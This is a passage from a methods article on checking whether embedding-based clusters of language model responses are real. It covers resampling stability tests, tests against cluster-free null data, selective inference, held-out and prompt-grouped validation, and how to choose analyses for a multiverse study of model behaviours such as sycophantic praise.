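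| A behavior has a certain frequency | Count it in fresh responses with a validated judge |
| Two models differ | Use mutual information for any difference at all, and a judge calibrated separately for each model for a particular behavior |
| A behavior is associated with a feature of the prompt | Use a judge that sees only the response, on fresh prompts with and without the feature |

The analyst could also test the last claim by computing mutual information between the clusters and the prompt feature, instead of between the clusters and the model. This is reliable only if the vectors exclude the prompt, which the psychological-risk study's vectors include. Even then, responses often repeat words from their prompts. To test whether anorexia prompts make a model more likely to enable harm, an analyst would need a definition of enabling that doesn't mention food and a judge that can apply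 it equally well to responses about other subjects.

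## How can one tell whether a cluster is real?

No single test can show that a cluster is real. The best evidence is that a cluster found in responses to some prompts reappears in responses to others. Resampling can show that the same texts are repeatedly grouped together, but this is weaker evidence because k-means can split a smooth continuum of responses in the same places every time.

The last section held the responses fixed and changed the specification. Most of the tests below do the reverse.

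### Resampling one cluster at a time

Christian Hennig proposed a widely used test of individual clusters in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007). The analyst clusters all n responses, then draws n responses at random with replacement (a bootstrap sample) and clusters the sample with the same settings. The sample leaves out about 37% of the responses and repeats some of the others. For each original cluster, the analyst keeps only the members in the sample and records their Jaccard index with the most similar new cluster. The cluster's stability is the mean of this index over perhaps 100 samples.

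Suppose an original cluster holds 200 refusals, of which 126 are in the sample. If the most similar new cluster contains 110 of those 126 and 14 other responses, the Jaccard index is 110/140 = 0.79.

By convention, a cluster with a mean above 0.85 counts as highly stable, according to DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real*. Analysts usually accept a cluster at 0.75 and distrust it below 0.6. One partition can contain both very stable and very unstable clusters, so an analyst might keep only four of fifteen.

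These thresholds don't adjust for cluster size. A cluster with 90% of the responses would score about 0.82 against a random group of the same size, because the two groups share 81% of all responses and together cover 99%. For a cluster with half the responses, the chance level is about 0.33. The analyst should therefore compute the score for random partitions with the same cluster sizes, as with the merged matches in the last section.

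Drawing with replacement also creates exact copies, which a density-based algorithm can mistake for a dense region. A random subset drawn without replacement is safer for HDBSCAN. The R function clusterboot, described in R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, offers subsetting and two schemes that add noise. Von Luxburg (2010) warns in *Clustering stability* that, with any such scheme, too large a change can destroy the structure the analyst is looking for, while too small a change makes any clustering look stable.

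### Prediction strength and consensus clustering

Tibshirani and Walther's prediction strength (2005) measures how well clusters from one part of the data predict the clustering of another. The analyst splits the responses into training and test halves, groups each half into k clusters, and then assigns every test response to the nearest training center. Each test cluster's score is the share of its pairs of responses that are assigned to the same training center. The prediction strength is the lowest of these scores, and the usual rule is to choose the largest k for which it reaches about 0.8.

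Counting pairs makes this stricter than it sounds. If the training centers assign eight of a test cluster's ten responses to one cluster and two to another, 28 + 1 = 29 of the 45 pairs stay together, for a score of 0.64. Because the method takes the minimum score across clusters, one bad cluster can rule out a value of k at which all the others replicate. An analyst interested in one behavior should look at the score of the cluster that contains it.

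In consensus clustering, the analyst clusters many random subsets of the responses and records in a matrix, for each pair, how often the two shared a cluster when both were in the subset. If two responses were both in 50 subsets and shared a cluster in 45, their entry is 0.9. Entries near 0 or 1 indicate a stable partition, and a response with many middling entries does not clearly belong to any one cluster. The analyst can also cluster the matrix itself to get a final partition that depends less on any single run.

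The matrix grows with the square of the number of responses. The psychological-risk study's 51,693 harmful responses make 1.3 billion pairs, so an analyst might run the method on a sample of a few thousand.

### CARVE, step by step

Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, combine these ideas in a software package for Python and R. The analyst supplies the vectors, a list of algorithms and settings to compare, the number of repetitions and the share of the data to draw each time. For each algorithm and setting, CARVE repeats the following steps:

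1. It draws two subsamples independently. With 1,000 responses and a share of 80%, each has 800 responses, and about 640 are in both. The 200 responses outside the first subsample are the held-out set.
2. It clusters the two subsamples and the held-out set separately.
3. It calculates the ARI between the two subsamples' partitions on the responses they have in common. This is the stability score.
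4. It trains a classifier, by default a random forest of 100 decision trees, to predict the cluster labels of the first subsample from the vectors. The classifier then labels the held-out set, and the ARI between these labels and the held-out set's own clusters is the generalizability score.
5. It updates a consensus matrix. It also matches the predicted and actual held-out clusters with the Hungarian algorithm and records which responses the classifier got wrong.

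The averages of the two ARIs describe the whole partition. For a single response, stability depends on how close the entries in its row of the consensus matrix are to zero or one, and generalizability is the share of held-out rounds in which the classifier labeled it correctly. A cluster's scores are the averages of these values over its members.

By default, CARVE chooses the largest k whose stability is within one standard error of the best. If k = 4 scores 0.82 with a standard error of 0.02 and k = 6 scores 0.81, the rule selects 6 over 4. This counteracts the tendency of coarse partitions to be the most stable. But the standard error shrinks with more repetitions, so the number of repetitions can change the chosen k. Wycik and colleagues found the rule too conservative on some simulated data and proposed an alternative based on the spread of the individual scores.

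The tests of CARVE used six kinds of simulated data with five true clusters, and each method selected k from 3 to 7. The table covers the hardest version of each task, with 20 datasets per task. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how closely the resulting partition matches the true clusters.

| Simulated clusters | ARI, CARVE stability | ARI, silhouette | Correct k, CARVE stability | Correct k, silhouette |
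|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round clouds | 0.77 | 0.79 | 30% | 40% |
| Clouds with many outliers | 0.70 | 0.58 | 15% | 15% |
| The same with 1,536 noise features | 0.88 | 0.68 | 25% | 10% |
| Rings | 0.97 | 0.65 | 70% | 0% |
| Crescents | 1.00 | 0.57 | 100% | 0% |
| Rolled-up sheets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 10% | 5% |

Other simple indices beat both methods on the first two tasks. The Davies–Bouldin index, which also compares compactness with separation, reached 0.82 on the round clouds, and the gap statistic reached 0.81 on the clouds with outliers.

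The ARI columns overstate CARVE's advantage over the silhouette, because CARVE's partitions come from the consensus matrix while the silhouette's come from a single run. On the rings, even the correct k gave an ARI of only 0.78 in a single run, so much of CARVE's 0.97 must come from combining runs. The share of datasets on which each method chose the correct k is a fairer comparison. By that measure, CARVE is far better on rings and crescents, and the two methods are fairly close on the rest.

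The results are less encouraging for high-dimensional data such as text embeddings. On round clouds with 1,000 features, the silhouette found the correct k in half the datasets and CARVE's default rule found it in none. The ARI was 0.91 for the silhouette, 0.74 for CARVE's stability and 0.31 for its generalizability. Wycik and colleagues attribute the 0.31 to the random forest and recommend more trees or a different classifier for such data. For k-means clusters, assigning each held-out text to the nearest center is an obvious substitute for the forest. Round clouds also suit the silhouette unusually well. CARVE did better in the simulation where most of the features were noise, but neither simulation closely resembles text embeddings.

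Developers' tests of their own methods deserve some caution. In *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022) made the algorithm Rock appear to beat its rivals by selecting datasets, settings and competitors, although studies done after Rock's introduction had found no general advantage.

CARVE can also choose a normalization and a dimensionality reduction at random in each repetition, which resembles a small multiverse analysis. But it fits them to all the data before drawing the two subsamples. If UMAP has split one group in two, the split appears in both subsamples, and the stability score doesn't reveal the problem. To test UMAP as well, the analyst has to rerun it separately on each subsample.

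### What ERICA measures differently

*ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) follows individual points instead of comparing partitions. It clusters a random 80% of the data, assigns each held-out point to one of the resulting clusters and repeats this 200 times, so each point is held out about 40 times. It uses the cluster centers to match each run's clusters to those of the full dataset. A point's score is the share of its assignments that went to its most frequent cluster. ERICA averages these scores within each cluster and then across clusters.

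Unlike CARVE, ERICA needs no classifier and doesn't cluster the held-out points separately, which helps when a behavior is rare. If 2% of 1,000 responses show a behavior, a held-out set of 200 contains about four of them. That is too few to form a cluster, but they can still be assigned to an existing one. ERICA also records which other clusters the points were assigned to. If points from cluster 4 are often assigned to cluster 1, the analyst may want to merge the two.

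A high score doesn't identify the right k. Sorooshyari and colleagues simulated four equal clusters with evenly spaced centers on a line. With k-means and 100 features, the score was 1 at k = 2, 0.82 at k = 3, 0.99 at k = 4 and 0.87 at k = 5. Two clusters get a perfect score because there is one best way to cut the line in half. The score is lower at k = 3 because the algorithm has to merge two neighboring clusters, and the three possible mergers are equally good. ERICA therefore selects the largest k that scores at least as high as k − 1, which is 4 here. This rule found the four clusters in most of the simulations, but with k-means and only 100 noisy points it selected two, which scored 0.99.

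The algorithms gave different results on real data. In three datasets of gene activity in breast tumors, ERICA selected between two and seven clusters, depending on the dataset and the algorithm. It never selected four, the number of molecular subtypes of breast cancer that researchers commonly distinguish.

Sorooshyari and colleagues suggest 1/k as the score for data without structure, but this is too low. Even if each point were assigned to one of two clusters at random, its more frequent cluster would receive about 56% of 40 assignments on average, rather than 50%. Scores from k-means would be higher still, because it draws a boundary even when the data have no clusters, and most points are far enough from that boundary to stay on the same side.

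### A wrong number of clusters can be stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proved that this problem is general. K-means tries to find the partition with the smallest average squared distance between points and their centers. In a large sample, this average is close to its value in the whole population. So if one partition is better than every other that differs from it noticeably, an algorithm that finds the best partition of each sample will land near that one every time. Any two results will then be close to each other, which makes the clustering stable. This holds whether or not k equals the number of groups.

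Clusters can be stable even when the data contains no groups. If responses are spread evenly along a line, the best partition into k clusters is k equal intervals, so every k is stable given enough data. If real conversations form a continuous manifold, as Tamkin and colleagues suspect, an analyst could find stable clusters at many values of k, and none of the boundaries would mean much.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how a tiny change in the data can make a wrong k stable. Suppose refusals are spread evenly from 0 to 4 on some scale and answers from 12 to 16, and the analyst sets k = 3. K-means has to split one of the two groups. The average squared distance to the center is 1.33 in a group left whole and 0.33 in a group cut in half. If refusals and answers are equally common, splitting either gives an overall average of 0.83, so chance differences between samples decide which group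 k-means splits, and the result is unstable.

Now suppose answers make up 51% of the responses. Splitting the answers gives 0.823 and splitting the refusals gives 0.843, so splitting the answers is the single best partition. With 1,000 responses, k-means would still split the refusals in about a third of samples, but with 100,000 it would almost never do so. The analyst would then see three very stable clusters in data with two groups. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor tool for choosing k. *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, a follow-up, proves that for distributions on finitely many points, the stability of k-means depends only on the number of best solutions.

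### How much stability can still tell an analyst

The theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best partition, but von Luxburg's overview notes that k-means in practice can stop at a worse one. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg, 2012) analyzes k-means as it is used in practice and defends choosing k by stability under certain conditions. If k matches the number of groups and each group gets one starting center, every run reaches nearly the same solution. If k is larger, the extra centers can start in different groups from run to run and stay there, so the result is unstable.

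Following the advice to restart k-means many times brings the algorithm closer to the ideal one in the theorem, so it can remove the instability that would have revealed too large a k. An analyst who uses restarts for the published partition should also check how much the partitions from single runs differ.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, the boundaries move slightly and the texts near them change clusters. More texts change if a boundary runs through a crowded region than if it runs through a gap. Shamir and Tishby showed, in work that von Luxburg also covers, that two values of k that would both be perfectly stable with unlimited data can therefore differ in stability at a given sample size. Comparisons between values of k therefore need the same number of responses.

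Stability tests also need a baseline, because instability tends to rise with k even in data without clusters. One can divide the observed instability by the instability of unclustered data or by the instability after shuffling the cluster labels. Von Luxburg knew of no convincing comparison of these methods, and had found that the correction often made no difference. The safest use of stability is to reject clusters that fail the test.

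Stability under resampling is also weak evidence that a cluster is real. Resampling usually leaves each text's vector unchanged, so anything the embedder picks up can produce a stable cluster. Suppose a company's filter returns the same sentence for 300 blocked requests. The copies all have the same vector, so nearly every resample will group them and the Jaccard index will be close to 1. They come from one template, so counting them as 300 independent decisions to refuse would be a mistake. Length can have the same effect. If an evaluation cuts off responses at 500 tokens, the truncated ones may form a stable cluster that reflects the limit more than the model.

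To test whether duplicates produced a cluster, the analyst can keep one copy of each group of near-identical responses and repeat the clustering. For other artifacts, the analyst can train a simple classifier to predict cluster membership from length, language, formatting and whether the response reached the token limit. If the classifier identifies nearly all the members, the cluster may be an artifact, but some behaviors also have a typical length, such as curt refusals, which are short by definition. Comparing only responses of similar length can help separate the two explanations.

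### Testing against data with no clusters

A more direct test compares the clustering with what the same procedure finds in data that have no clusters. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, set out the general form. The analyst first chooses a model of data without clusters and a statistic that measures cluster quality, such as the silhouette or a stability score. The analyst then simulates M datasets from the model, applies the whole clustering procedure to each and calculates

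p = (number of simulated datasets that score at least as high as the real one + 1) / (M + 1).

If three of 99 simulated datasets score at least as high as the real data, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The test must recluster every simulated dataset, which *FailureScope*'s permutation test did not do. If the real analysis tried every k from 2 to 15 and kept the best silhouette, the analysis of each simulated dataset must do the same.

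Choosing a model of data without clusters is difficult. A uniform distribution is a poor choice because text embeddings have correlated coordinates and often point in similar directions, so almost any collection of texts would differ from it, with or without clusters. Shuffling each coordinate separately across texts keeps the spread of values but destroys the correlations, so a low p-value could reflect the correlations alone. A single Gaussian distribution with the same means and correlations as the real vectors is a better comparison. If the real vectors have length one, the analyst should also rescale the simulated vectors to length one.

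Even this comparison is too easy to pass in most behavioral evaluations. Responses to 20 prompts on different subjects will clump by subject, so the test will correctly reject a single cloud. To test for clusters of behavior, the analyst can simulate a separate cloud for each prompt, with that prompt's own mean and a spread estimated from all the prompts together. A low p-value then suggests structure beyond the differences between prompts, but it doesn't show that each of 15 clusters is real.

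Some uses of clusters don't need such a test. Ullmann and colleagues give the example of market segmentation, where a company may be satisfied with groups of similar customers even if no gaps separate them. An analyst who uses clusters only to find responses worth reading can also divide a continuum wherever it is convenient. But an analyst who claims to have found fifteen distinct patterns does need the test.

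### Why clusters always seem to differ

Analysts sometimes support a cluster by testing whether it differs from its neighbor on the same vectors that formed it. This test nearly always finds a difference, even when the data come from a single group. For example, if 100 values from one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 are split at the middle, the means of the two halves are about 1.6 apart. An ordinary t-test then gives a t of about 13, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

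Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that such tests produce an extremely large number of false positives, even if the analyst defines the clusters on one dataset and tests them on another, which usually solves this kind of problem. In the example, the analyst would find the midpoint in one sample and use it to divide a second. The new halves would again be about 1.6 apart, but this difference isn't evidence of two groups, because the analyst sorts the new values by size and then tests whether their sizes differ.

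Their remedy, a selective test, takes into account that the algorithm chose the clusters. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that there is no true difference and that the algorithm returned these clusters. To calculate it, the method moves the two clusters closer together or farther apart, finds the distances at which the algorithm would still have formed them, and compares the observed distance only with those. A gap of 1.6 is ordinary for a bell curve that an algorithm has cut in half, so it would no longer count as strong evidence. Gao and colleagues developed the test for hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten (2022) extended it to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

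The calculation relies on normally distributed noise with a known or well-estimated variance. Embeddings of length one can't meet this condition exactly, and the two papers don't cover pipelines with UMAP and HDBSCAN. The test also compares only two clusters at a time, so an analyst who tests all 105 pairs of 15 clusters still has to correct for the number of tests.

Most claims in a behavioral evaluation don't need it, because they concern something outside the vectors. If the claim is that one model's responses fall into a cluster more often than another's, shuffling the model names gives a valid test, as in the last section. But with 50 clusters and no real differences, about 2.5 will pass a test at p < 0.05 on average, and an analyst who reports only the most striking one will probably report noise. Splitting the data does solve this selection problem, because the analyst can pick the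 cluster on one half and test the difference between the models on the other.

| Remedy | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Selective test | Two clusters have different true means | Depends on assumptions about noise that embeddings don't meet |
| Splitting the data | A finding chosen on one half holds on the other | Leaves fewer responses for finding clusters, and both halves come from the same collection |
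| Fresh data | The finding holds for new prompts and responses | Costs more, and the company may have updated the model in the meantime |

### Validation on held-out data

Ullmann and colleagues recommend setting aside validation data before the analysis starts. The analyst tries out embedders, algorithms and values of k on the discovery data, chooses one procedure, and only then uses the validation data. The more procedures an analyst tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance. If 40 procedures are equally good and their silhouette scores differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will score about 0.04 above the average, and most of that advantage will vanish on new data.

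Repeated subsampling can't replace holding out data if the analyst also used it to choose the procedure, because after 200 subsamples every response has influenced the choice. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) likewise advise splitting the data before any other step, including cleaning, and consider a follow-up experiment with completely new data the ideal.

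One analysis of a star catalog used 80% of the data for discovery, but Ullmann and colleagues prefer an even split because the validation data must also be large enough to form clusters. With an even split, a behavior with 30 examples has about 15 in each half, which may be too few for HDBSCAN to find at the same minimum cluster size. The analyst should scale the minimum cluster size to the size of the half.

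The analyst can use the validation data in two ways. In method-based validation, the analyst reruns the chosen procedure on this data and checks whether similar clusters appear, with similar sizes and similar differences between models. In result-based validation, the analyst assigns the new responses to the old clusters and checks whether the findings still hold. Method-based validation is the better test of whether a cluster would form again. Result-based validation suits claims about a cluster that already has a name and definition, and it also works for behaviors too rare to form a cluster in the smaller validation dataset.

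The choice of what to hold out depends on whether the clustered items are a sample or a fixed set. Ullmann and colleagues draw this distinction between items that represent a larger population, such as the responses a model might give, and items that are themselves of interest. For a fixed set, the analyst holds out some of the measurements instead of some of the items. *FailureScope* did roughly this when it kept its benchmark tasks and left out one model at a time.

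### Keeping each prompt's responses together

Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so splitting responses at random doesn't test whether the clusters would be meaningful for new prompts. Suppose an evaluation has 20 prompts with 50 responses each, and k-means with k = 20 recovers the prompts. A random split puts about 25 responses to each prompt in each half, so the same 20 clusters appear in both, and stability, prediction strength and held-out accuracy are all close to perfect.

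The analyst should therefore split by prompt, putting all responses to ten prompts in one half and all responses to the remaining ten in the other. Paraphrases of a prompt belong in the same half as the original. A cluster about poetry will then receive responses about another subject, and anyone who reads them will notice that its description no longer fits.

The ARI may not reveal the problem, though. Suppose k-means with k = 10 puts the responses to each of the ten prompts in each half in their own cluster. When the analyst assigns the second half's responses to the first half's clusters, all the responses to a prompt about taxes may go to the cluster about money. If the ten new prompts land in seven old clusters, with three of those receiving two prompts each, the ARI between the assigned labels and the second half's own clusters is 0.73. This would suggest that the clusters generalize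 well, although they only group responses by topic.

A better score measures how well the two sets of labels agree, within each new prompt, on which responses belong together. In the example, both sets put all of a prompt's responses in one cluster, so there is nothing to compare, and the analyst learns that the clusters don't describe different ways of responding. If the clusters separated refusals from answers, the two sets could agree or disagree about which responses to the same prompt were refusals.

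Bootstrap samples also need to be drawn by prompt. Suppose a cluster's 100 members all come from 2 of the 20 prompts. Resampling individual responses will almost always keep dozens of those members, so the cluster will look stable. If the analyst instead draws 20 prompts with replacement and keeps all the responses to each, about 12% of the samples will contain neither prompt. As published, CARVE and ERICA both draw individual data points, so an analyst would have to change that step.

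Prompts can also share a source. For example, all the scenarios in the psychological-risk study came from 18 reported cases. To test whether its fifteen subclusters apply to new cases, an analyst would have to put all the scenarios from a case in the same half of the data, which leaves nine cases in each half. If the anorexia cases all fell in one half, the cluster on enabling eating disorders could have almost no members in the other.

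## Which analyses belong in the multiverse?

A multiverse should contain only analyses that an expert could defend and that all estimate the same quantity. Weak analyses can hide a real effect, and near-copies of one analysis can make a fragile result look robust. With embedding clusters, an analyst can usually cross a few embedders that pass a validity check, a narrow range of cluster counts and several random seeds. Choices that change the quantity being estimated, such as embedding a summary instead of the full response, need separate multiverses.

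### Start with the estimand

The estimand is the quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. *Visualizing vastness* (2026) describes multiverse analysis as beginning with a general estimand, such as the effect of gender on wages, and estimating it with every plausible statistical model. "How sycophantic is model A?" is too vague to be an estimand. A usable estimand would be the difference between models A and B in the share of responses that praise the user's writing without giving reasons, across prompts in which users share their own work. This specifies the behavior, the models, the prompts and what the analyst counts.

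Some apparent analysis choices are actually choices between estimands. The psychological-risk study, for example, could report emotional minimization as a share of harmful responses or of all judged responses. Both rates can be correct, so a difference between them isn't evidence that the result is fragile.

### Equivalent, nonequivalent and uncertain options

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts analysis decisions by whether researchers have reason, before seeing any results, to expect the options to give the same answer.

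In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent for practical purposes. They measure the same thing about equally well, and their results should differ only through chance or quirks of the data. These options belong in the same multiverse.

In a Type N decision, the options are known not to be equivalent. One may measure the behavior less accurately, leave much less data, or estimate a different effect. The analyst should use the better option, or run a separate analysis if the other one answers a question of interest.

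In a Type U decision, nobody knows whether the options are equivalent or which is better. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend exploring each option separately. Pooling them would treat ignorance about which option is right as evidence that the choice doesn't matter.

The scheme is hard to apply. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, expect uncertain decisions to be common, and each one adds another multiverse for readers to follow. They also warn that researchers who haven't preregistered could call options equivalent when the results suit them.

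### How poor options hide a good answer

Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is best for each decision, only one specification in 32 (3%) combines all the best options. With three options per decision, only one in 243 (0.4%) does. Del Giudice and Gangestad call the worst cases "black holes" because the multiverse looks exhaustive but obscures the true effect.

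They demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Four blood markers measured inflammation, one of them poorly. Crossing 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant.

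Del Giudice and Gangestad then dropped the single markers, since a composite of several noisy measures is usually more accurate, and settled most of the choices about control variables by considering what causes what. This left two composites and three outlier rules, which combine into six specifications.

It remained uncertain whether to control for fatigue. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it biases the estimate. If inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue, the analyst should control for fatigue to isolate the direct effect. The six specifications were therefore run both ways. Leaving fatigue out was correct for these data, and all six estimates were then significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. With fatigue included, they lay between −0.04 and 0.01.

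The large multiverse's median hid the sign's dependence on fatigue, but Del Giudice and Gangestad acknowledge that most investigators would notice it from a specification curve, which is a plot of all the estimates in order of size with the choices behind each one shown underneath. Sorting the decisions could not show which of the two small multiverses was right, because that requires outside evidence about fatigue.

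The opposite mistake is to fill a multiverse with near-copies. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, imagine an analyst who computes the mean of a billion numbers a million times, leaving out a different unremarkable number each time. The results agree, but the analyst has tested nothing that could have changed them. Including both cosine and Euclidean distance for vectors of length one is a milder version of the same mistake.

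### Critique, persuasion and inference

Rohrer and colleagues argue that which analyses belong in a multiverse depends on its purpose. The 2016 paper that gave the method its name, which Gelman co-wrote, used it to critique a study linking women's fertility and relationship status to their political attitudes. The critics drew alternative data-processing choices from the original researchers' earlier publications, to show what those researchers might plausibly have done. A multiverse used for critique can even mix estimands, if the original researchers could have switched between them. For example, a critic of the psychological-risk study could fairly include both of its possible denominators.

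A multiverse can also persuade readers, but only if they accept the choice of specifications. Rohrer used one to argue that birth order has little effect on narrow personality traits. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference.

In 2019, Orben and Przybylski concluded from three datasets that digital technology has only a small association with adolescents' well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their analysis choices, built a new specification curve from the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Both conclusions can be true, since Twenge and colleagues' finding concerns only one kind of technology use in one group of adolescents.

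Shortened measures of well-being may also have pulled the median in Orben and Przybylski's multiverse toward zero. According to Del Giudice and Gangestad, the multiverse included more than 15,000 of them. One full questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores is signal. A single item would have a reliability of about 0.14. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so a correlation of 0.10 with the full questionnaire would be about 0.04 with a single item.

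The third use is inference, where researchers rely on the multiverse to decide what is true. Rohrer and colleagues think the multiverse fails here if its analyses answer different questions, because the answers need not agree. Their example is a dispute about *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (2025), in which Ganslmeier and Vlandas varied the control variables, countries, periods, outcome measures and other choices. From the resulting 3.6 billion combinations, they concluded that results in political science vary greatly.

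Katrin Auspurg reanalyzed the study. According to Rohrer and colleagues, many of the models were no longer justified once Auspurg chose a clear estimand, and those models had produced much of the variation. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a summary from Auspurg's research group, also criticizes crossing specifications mechanically and selecting among them by model fit.

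### The case for a wider multiverse

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified. For example, some studies of democracy use one index and some use another, and neither is clearly superior. Narrowing the multiverse before the analysis may exclude the disagreement that the analysis was supposed to measure. They add that over 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's restricted set are statistically insignificant, so union density still has no robust association with social spending.

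Their first point applies to embedders, since no one can say in general which is best. The second is weaker, because a count of insignificant results doesn't measure disagreement. A hundred analyses could give the same estimate and all fall just short of significance because the sample is small. A reasonable compromise is to base conclusions on the restricted multiverse and publish results for the disputed options separately, so readers who would have included them can see what changes.

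Linde and colleagues recommend small multiverses that concentrate on the most important choices, and suggest including a mix of choices about which data to use, how to measure the concept and which statistics to apply. Analysts should preregister their list of choices, because deciding which choices matter most is another opportunity to steer the result. Ideally, independent experts would review the list before anyone runs the analyses, as in a registered report, where a journal assesses the plan before the results exist.

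Linde and colleagues tested the approach on three published studies. The first had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. Across 144 specifications, every estimate that could be computed was positive, and about 66% were larger than the original. Some runs never finished, and all of those shared three settings with the original study. When they ran every specification ten times, at least half the runs of each one succeeded, so it is worth retrying a failed run before giving up on the specification.

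The second study concerned children's friendships. The finding that helpful children have more classroom relationships held in all but five of 324 specifications, while the finding that similarly helpful children associate with each other held in only 47. Some of that fragility reflects lost data, since only 3 to 12 of the 34 classrooms had usable models, depending on the specification, and fewer classrooms give wider intervals. The distance measure also mattered, as the second finding held in 41 of 162 specifications with the original measure and in 6 of 162 with squared differences.

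The third is closest to an embedding pipeline. The original researchers used a language model to detect personality traits in German politicians' statements and compared the parties. Linde and colleagues built 960 specifications with different text classifiers, prompts, samples and statistical models. Most estimates were in the same direction as the original, but one language model, Teuken, failed to classify more than half of the texts in every specification. The models also failed more often on some parties' texts than on others', which could bias the comparison.

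Linde and colleagues had trouble deciding whether the classifiers were equivalent. The original study had chosen the most accurate one, which would make the others inferior. Linde and colleagues treated them all as equivalent anyway, because an accuracy score doesn't show whether the errors fall evenly across parties. Two of the classifiers then gave consistently much lower estimates than the rest. Equivalent options shouldn't differ systematically, so "uncertain" would have been the better label. An analyst who finds the same pattern among embedders should report each embedder's results separately.

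### Sorting the choices in an embedding pipeline

The table applies the three types to the estimand about unexplained praise. It is for an analyst who uses hand-labeled examples to find the matching cluster in each specification and compares the two models' shares of responses in that cluster, instead of counting the behavior with a validated judge.

| Decision | Defensible options | Kind | What to do |
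|---|---|---|---|
| Text to embed | Full response, or a summary of how the model treated the user's work | Not equivalent | Separate multiverses |
| Embedder | Three with different base models | Equivalent if they do about equally well on labeled pairs | Cross |
| Centering | None, or subtract the mean vector and rescale to length one | Equivalent on the same condition | Cross |
| Distance metric | Cosine or Euclidean, on vectors of length one | Near-duplicates | Fix |
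| Algorithm | k-means on the full vectors, or UMAP followed by HDBSCAN | Uncertain, partly because HDBSCAN leaves some texts unassigned | Separate multiverses |
| UMAP settings | 15 or 50 neighbors, 5 or 30 dimensions | Equivalent if the behavior has far more than 50 examples | Cross |
| Minimum cluster size | 100, 150 or 200 | Equivalent if the behavior is common enough | Cross |
| Number of clusters | 8, 10 or 12 | Equivalent | Cross |
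| Number of clusters | 10 or 200 | Usually not equivalent | Separate multiverses |
| Random seed | Five, chosen in advance | Equivalent | Cross, then average |
| Near-identical responses | Keep all, or keep one of each | Not equivalent | Fix: keep all, since the estimand counts responses |

With 10 clusters, one cluster may contain most of the unexplained praise, but with 200, the best match may contain only gushing praise of poems, so its share measures a narrower behavior. Analyses with 10 and 200 clusters can still go in the same multiverse if the analyst only wants to know how many specifications would have revealed the praise. Changing the seed never changes what the analysis measures, but five seeds aren't five independent pieces of evidence, so the analyst should average over them within each combination of the other choices.

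Options that are defensible separately may not be defensible together. *Multicurious*, an interdisciplinary guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), advises judging the whole pipeline by whether it would survive peer review as the only analysis in a paper. For example, a minimum cluster size of 200 is reasonable for a common behavior, but not after the analyst has cut the data to a subset with only 150 examples of it.

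### Testing embedders before seeing results

The multiverse should exclude any embedder that can't distinguish responses that show the behavior from responses that don't. To test for this, two people label pairs of responses, without knowing which model wrote them, until they have 100 pairs that treat the user's work the same way and 100 that treat it differently. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so topic can't help the embedder tell the two sets apart. The sets should also contain equal numbers of pairs in which one model wrote both responses, because otherwise an embedder could pass by recognizing writing style.

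The analyst then calculates how often a randomly chosen "same" pair has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen "different" pair. Guessing would give 50%. If no response appears in more than one pair, the standard error at 50% is about 4 percentage points, so a score of 55% could easily be luck. The analyst might exclude any embedder that scores below 70%. Each embedder should be tested with and without centering.

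Excluding options in this way is different from picking the embedder that gives the best result. In their simulation, Del Giudice and Gangestad judged the poor blood marker by its weak correlations with the other markers and with a related gene, not by its correlation with depression. Such a check is legitimate even after data collection, though they prefer to preregister it. Here, the analyst must set the passing threshold and drop the options that fail it before comparing the two models.

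### Counting and computing the specifications

For each kind of text, the k-means multiverse in the table has 3 embedders × 2 centering options × 3 cluster counts (leaving out k = 200) × 5 seeds = 90 specifications. The HDBSCAN multiverse has 3 embedders × 2 centering options × 2 neighbor counts × 2 numbers of dimensions × 3 minimum cluster sizes × 5 seeds = 360. With two kinds of text, there are four multiverses and 900 specifications in total.

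The 900 analyses need only six sets of vectors, one for each combination of three embedders and two kinds of text, and the analyst can save and reuse them. Centering saved vectors takes a moment. UMAP needs 240 runs, since each run works for all three minimum cluster sizes, and would take 40 hours at ten minutes a run. Saving the summaries avoids paying a language model to rewrite them, but hides how much they would vary if it did. Summarizing a few hundred responses a second time would give some idea of that variation.

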